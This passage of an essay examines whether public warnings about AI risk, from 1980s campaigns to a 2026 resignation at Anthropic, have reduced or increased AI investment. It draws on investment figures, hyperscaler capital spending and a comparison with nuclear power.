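### Did alarm feed the hype?

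Another version of the claim is that warnings exaggerate what AI can do, and funders leave when it falls short. Weizenbaum and the campaigners do not fit this version, because they were trying to lower expectations. The closest match is the warning about Japan. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, who had led the work on the chemistry program DENDRAL and helped found Teknowledge, told Congress that "the era of reasoning machines is inevitable" and that Japan might get there first. Robert Cooper, then DARPA's director, had visited Japan and concluded that it was far behind, but he later admitted using the Japanese threat "unabashedly" to win support for Strategic Computing.

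That alarm helped bring in money by making powerful AI seem closer than it was, and disappointment followed within a few years. However, Feigenbaum and Cooper wanted Congress to fear that America would build AI too slowly. Their success is evidence that a frightening forecast can add to hype, but it is not an example of funders leaving because they feared AI.

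## Does the investment boom since 2023 count against the claim?

The campaigners of the 1980s were outsiders who worried mainly about weapons, whereas the warnings in 2023 came from people who ran the leading AI companies. That March, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for six months. On 30 May, more than 350 researchers, executives and others signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023), who covered both for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the statement's signatories.

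Public alarm about AI rose again in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned after four months at the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent. Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

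### Warnings and money since 2021

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has a consistent yearly series for AI investment by companies worldwide, which combines private investment, mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes and public share offerings. It excludes what the big technology companies spend on their own data centres, which they record as capital expenditure. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives yearly totals for that spending, and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the 2026 results of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. The two kinds of spending overlap because AI start-ups use much of the money they raise to rent computers from these companies.

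| Year | Prominent warnings | Corporate AI investment, $bn (Stanford HAI) | Capital expenditure, $bn (Vanguard; 2026 from Fitzgerald) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | 361 | 131 |
| 2022 | – | 253 | 159 |
| 2023 | Pause letter, extinction statement | 201 | 154 |
| 2024 | – | 253 | 241 |
| 2025 | – | 582 | 416 |
| 2026 | Coxon and Hubinger | – | over 515 by the end of September |

Investment fell by 21 per cent in 2023, the year of the letter and the statement, but it had already fallen by 30 per cent in 2022. A drop in mergers and acquisitions accounted for about three-quarters of the 2023 fall. Private investment in AI companies fell only from $113 billion to $104 billion.

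Capital expenditure also dipped slightly in 2023. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* shows that Meta and Amazon's cloud business cut their spending that year, while Microsoft raised its own by 45 per cent. As OpenAI's partner, Microsoft had seen early what ChatGPT could do. Google took more than a year after ChatGPT's release to speed up its building. If the warnings had driven these decisions, the company closest to Altman would probably not have increased its spending the most.

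Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* uses regulatory filings to track the same four companies and Oracle. Their combined spending grew by about 70 per cent a year from GPT-4's release to the end of 2025. GPT-4 came out in the same month as the pause letter, so the surge and the warnings began almost together. Not all of the money went into AI, and Epoch AI notes that the companies do not disclose the exact share and that Amazon's total includes warehouses and lorries.

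In the third quarter of 2026 the four companies spent over $210 billion, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Amazon spent $78.7 billion, Google $51.4 billion, Microsoft $45.2 billion and Meta $34.9 billion. Coxon resigned too late in the quarter to have had much effect on those figures, so the plans the companies described in October are more useful. Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Google said its spending would "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a total of a trillion dollars that year.

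Microsoft did lower its forecast for 2026 by $5 billion a few weeks after the warnings. But it attributed the cut to outside suppliers delivering capacity late, and its finance chief said that demand still exceeded supply.

### What the boom cannot rule out

These figures show that prominent alarm is not enough to make funding collapse. The heads of leading laboratories warned of extinction, and two years later investment reached a record.

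The rise in investment since 2023 does not show that the alarm cost the field nothing. In an example with invented numbers, investment rises from 20 to 100 over several years in which famous scientists warn of catastrophe. If it would have reached 120 without the warnings, the alarm has cost the field 20, or a sixth of what it would otherwise have received. If it would have reached only 90, the alarm has added 10. Recorded investment rises fivefold in both cases, so it cannot show whether the alarm reduced funding or increased it.

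Even a loss of 20 out of 120 would be far too small to count as an AI winter, though it would support ITIF's more modest complaint that panic discourages some investment.

Comparing countries is a crude way to check whether investment would have grown even faster without the warnings. Many of the best-known warnings came from people at American companies, so if they strongly deterred investors, the effect might be expected to appear first in the United States. But private AI investment in 2025 grew by 160 per cent in the United States, 32 per cent in China and 7 per cent in Europe, according to Stanford HAI. This is weak evidence against a deterrent effect, since the leading companies are American, warnings cross borders, and the figures leave out Chinese state funds. Statements from investors that they had held back because AI was dangerous would be better evidence of a loss.

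Shareholders were alarmed in October 2026, but about profits. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13 per cent of its market value in a day, the worst one-day fall in its history. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) attributes the fall to disappointing earnings and revenue, and to worries about slowing growth in Google's search business. Alphabet's capital expenditure had reached 121 per cent of its operating cash flow. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes.

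That borrowing could make the boom more sensitive to opinion. A company can ignore a nervous public while it builds data centres out of its own profits, but once it needs money from shareholders and lenders, their fears matter more, whether they are about extinction or, as in October, about returns.

### Why the money came anyway

The warnings came just as AI products began to sell. Stanford HAI estimates that by early 2026 OpenAI's revenue was running at about $25 billion a year and Anthropic's at $19 billion. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Amazon's finance chief defended the company's spending in October 2025 by citing "the potential for strong returns", according to CFO Dive. An investor could share Hinton's fears and still find that argument persuasive, particularly if refusing to invest would only leave the profits to someone else.

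Rivalry gave companies and governments another reason to spend. At the White House in January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres. In March, China announced a $138 billion state venture fund for AI and other technologies. Warnings that AI will be extremely powerful could make such a race more urgent, as talk of Japanese competition did in the 1980s.

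AI funding also comes from more sources than it once did. Early AI in America depended on one defence agency, where a sceptical director could do a great deal of damage. In 2025 investors made 5,505 private investments in AI companies, so a frightened investor was easier to replace. The largest sums are still concentrated, however, since only 28 of those deals exceeded a billion dollars and four companies do most of the building. If a few chief executives changed their minds, the effect would be large. The boom is also mostly private, so it is weak evidence on whether alarm could make university researchers lose public grants, which was part of Atkinson's original worry.

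### Does alarm attract investment?

Some critics think the warnings brought money in. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted by the AI Now Institute, argued that "the spectre of AI as an all-powerful machine" drives countries to compete for AI. The editors wrote that this helps technology companies because it encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation.

OpenAI, which Musk backed while he was warning about AI, is the best example of alarm leading to investment. Russell and Tegmark described the money behind it as an investment in "beneficial AI research". OpenAI was founded in 2015, and its release of ChatGPT in 2022 set off the boom. Worry about AI therefore helped create the company that drew investors to AI. But another company might have released something similar soon afterwards, and most people who have invested since then did not need to fear AI to want a share of the profits.

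The reaction to Hubinger's post in 2026 shows how hard it is to tell whether alarm attracts or deters investors. Anthropic was weeks from a planned stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Axios reported that people saw the post either as a public relations disaster or as deliberate "fear marketing". Those who saw a disaster assumed that talk of extinction deters investors, while those who saw marketing assumed that it attracts them. Axios also pointed out that influential figures in AI had been saying much the same for years, so the post can be explained without a marketing plan.

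Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that executives talked about future catastrophe to distract politicians from present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. He points out that none of the executives who called for a pause in March 2023 actually paused. That is suspicious, but a company that sincerely wanted everyone to stop might still refuse to stop alone. If he is right about the effect, alarm has protected investment by delaying regulation, the reverse of what the restriction version predicts.

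The exaggeration version also predicts a boom, followed by a fall when AI disappoints. The LPE Project's *The real AI threat is the bubble not the apocalypse* criticizes even politicians hostile to Silicon Valley for repeating its hype. Its example is a report by Senator Bernie Sanders warning that AI could replace up to 97 million American jobs in ten years. A warning about job losses could raise expectations of AI in the same way as a warning about extinction.

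### Restrictions in 2026

Atkinson now puts more emphasis on the restriction version. In February 2026 he argued that the real danger to AI was "self-inflicted policy mistakes", and ITIF's summary of his article lists premature taxation and overregulation first among the things to avoid.

Congress had become more interested in regulation by the autumn. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that Coxon's resignation brought calls for action within two days. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, accused the companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first". Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually stresses the need to beat China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed. Sanders had already proposed a ban on superintelligence and a moratorium on data centres.

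By early December none of the major proposals was law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news site Transformer, describes three bills that would let the federal government block dangerous models. Investors therefore face a credible threat of restriction, partly because of alarm about AI risk. No loss of funding has followed so far, and in late October the companies were still planning to spend more.

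A moratorium on data centres could change this quickly, because so much of the money goes to them, but alarm about AI risk would not necessarily be the cause. Axios reports that until September 2026 much of the backlash against AI concerned lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and the data centres themselves. Someone who opposes a data centre over rising electricity prices would oppose it even if AI were perfectly safe. Now that senators are also talking about extinction, it will be harder to tell which fear led to a new law.

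The laboratories might also restrict themselves. In November 2026, Axios reported that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

A laboratory that withholds a model for safety reasons still has its funding, staff and computers, and can use these resources to make the model safe. In an AI winter, by contrast, researchers want to continue but cannot find funding. A long enough pause could lead to a shortage of money, since a company with nothing new to sell would eventually disappoint its investors. But a fall in releases, or even in spending, would need an explanation before anyone counted it as a loss of support. In late 2024, for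 example, Microsoft slowed its data-centre building and abandoned leases while it was renegotiating its relationship with OpenAI, but it soon sped up again.

### When fear stopped a nuclear plant

Fear has reduced investment in other technologies. The usual example is nuclear power in the United States, where a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. For about three decades afterward, American utilities ordered no new reactors that they went on to build. The accident made the public more afraid and led to stricter and costlier safety rules. But the decline had begun in the mid-1970s, when utilities started cancelling reactors because construction costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected, not because of warnings.

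Austria is a better example for people who worry about the effects of alarm. It had finished building its first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf, when the government put the plant's opening to a referendum on 5 November 1978. Opponents warned about accidents and radioactive waste, and 50.5 per cent of voters rejected it. Parliament banned nuclear power the following month, and the plant never opened. The vote came almost five months before the Three Mile Island accident, so warnings influenced the result more than any accident did. Party politics may also have contributed, because Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he would resign if he lost, which gave his opponents another reason to vote no.

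So warnings can wipe out an investment when they persuade voters and the government acts. This is the restriction version of the claim, and a strict enough law could do the same to investment in AI. But Austria had only one plant to stop, while AI companies build in many countries and can move some of their work. Another difference is that the nuclear industry, as Kayser-Bril points out, always played down the risk of catastrophe, while some of the best-known warnings about AI come from people who are building it and asking investors for more money.

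### Could a crash discredit the warnings?

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and its risks, has the opposite worry to Atkinson's. In May 2024 he considered how a market collapse would affect the people giving the warnings, in *AI stocks could crash. And that could have implications for AI safety* (Todd, 2024). Shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had fallen by more than half in 2018, 2020 and 2022. Based on the price of options on the shares, he put the chance of another such fall within a year at about 15 per cent. He thought a sell-off might start if AI revenue missed just one yearly doubling, even if the technology kept improving.

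Todd expected a crash to hurt AI safety work in two ways. Many of its donors owned shares in AI companies, or other shares that would fall at the same time, so they would have less to give. And people who had urged caution could get "branded as alarmists" who had fallen for a bubble, which would make new safety policies harder to pass for some years. He did not consider this reaction rational. A 50 per cent fall in AI shares might lengthen his forecast for transformative AI by a couple of years, but it would hardly change his view of how much effort the risks deserved.

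If the crash Todd describes happens, it will be the first collapse in AI funding to follow prominent alarm about AI risk, and some people will probably blame the alarm. They would still need to show that investors left because of it. In Todd's account, investors leave because revenue disappoints them, and the warnings then lose credibility. Todd concluded that he should be more careful about hyping what AI would do in the short term, so that the case for safety would not seem to depend on those predictions.
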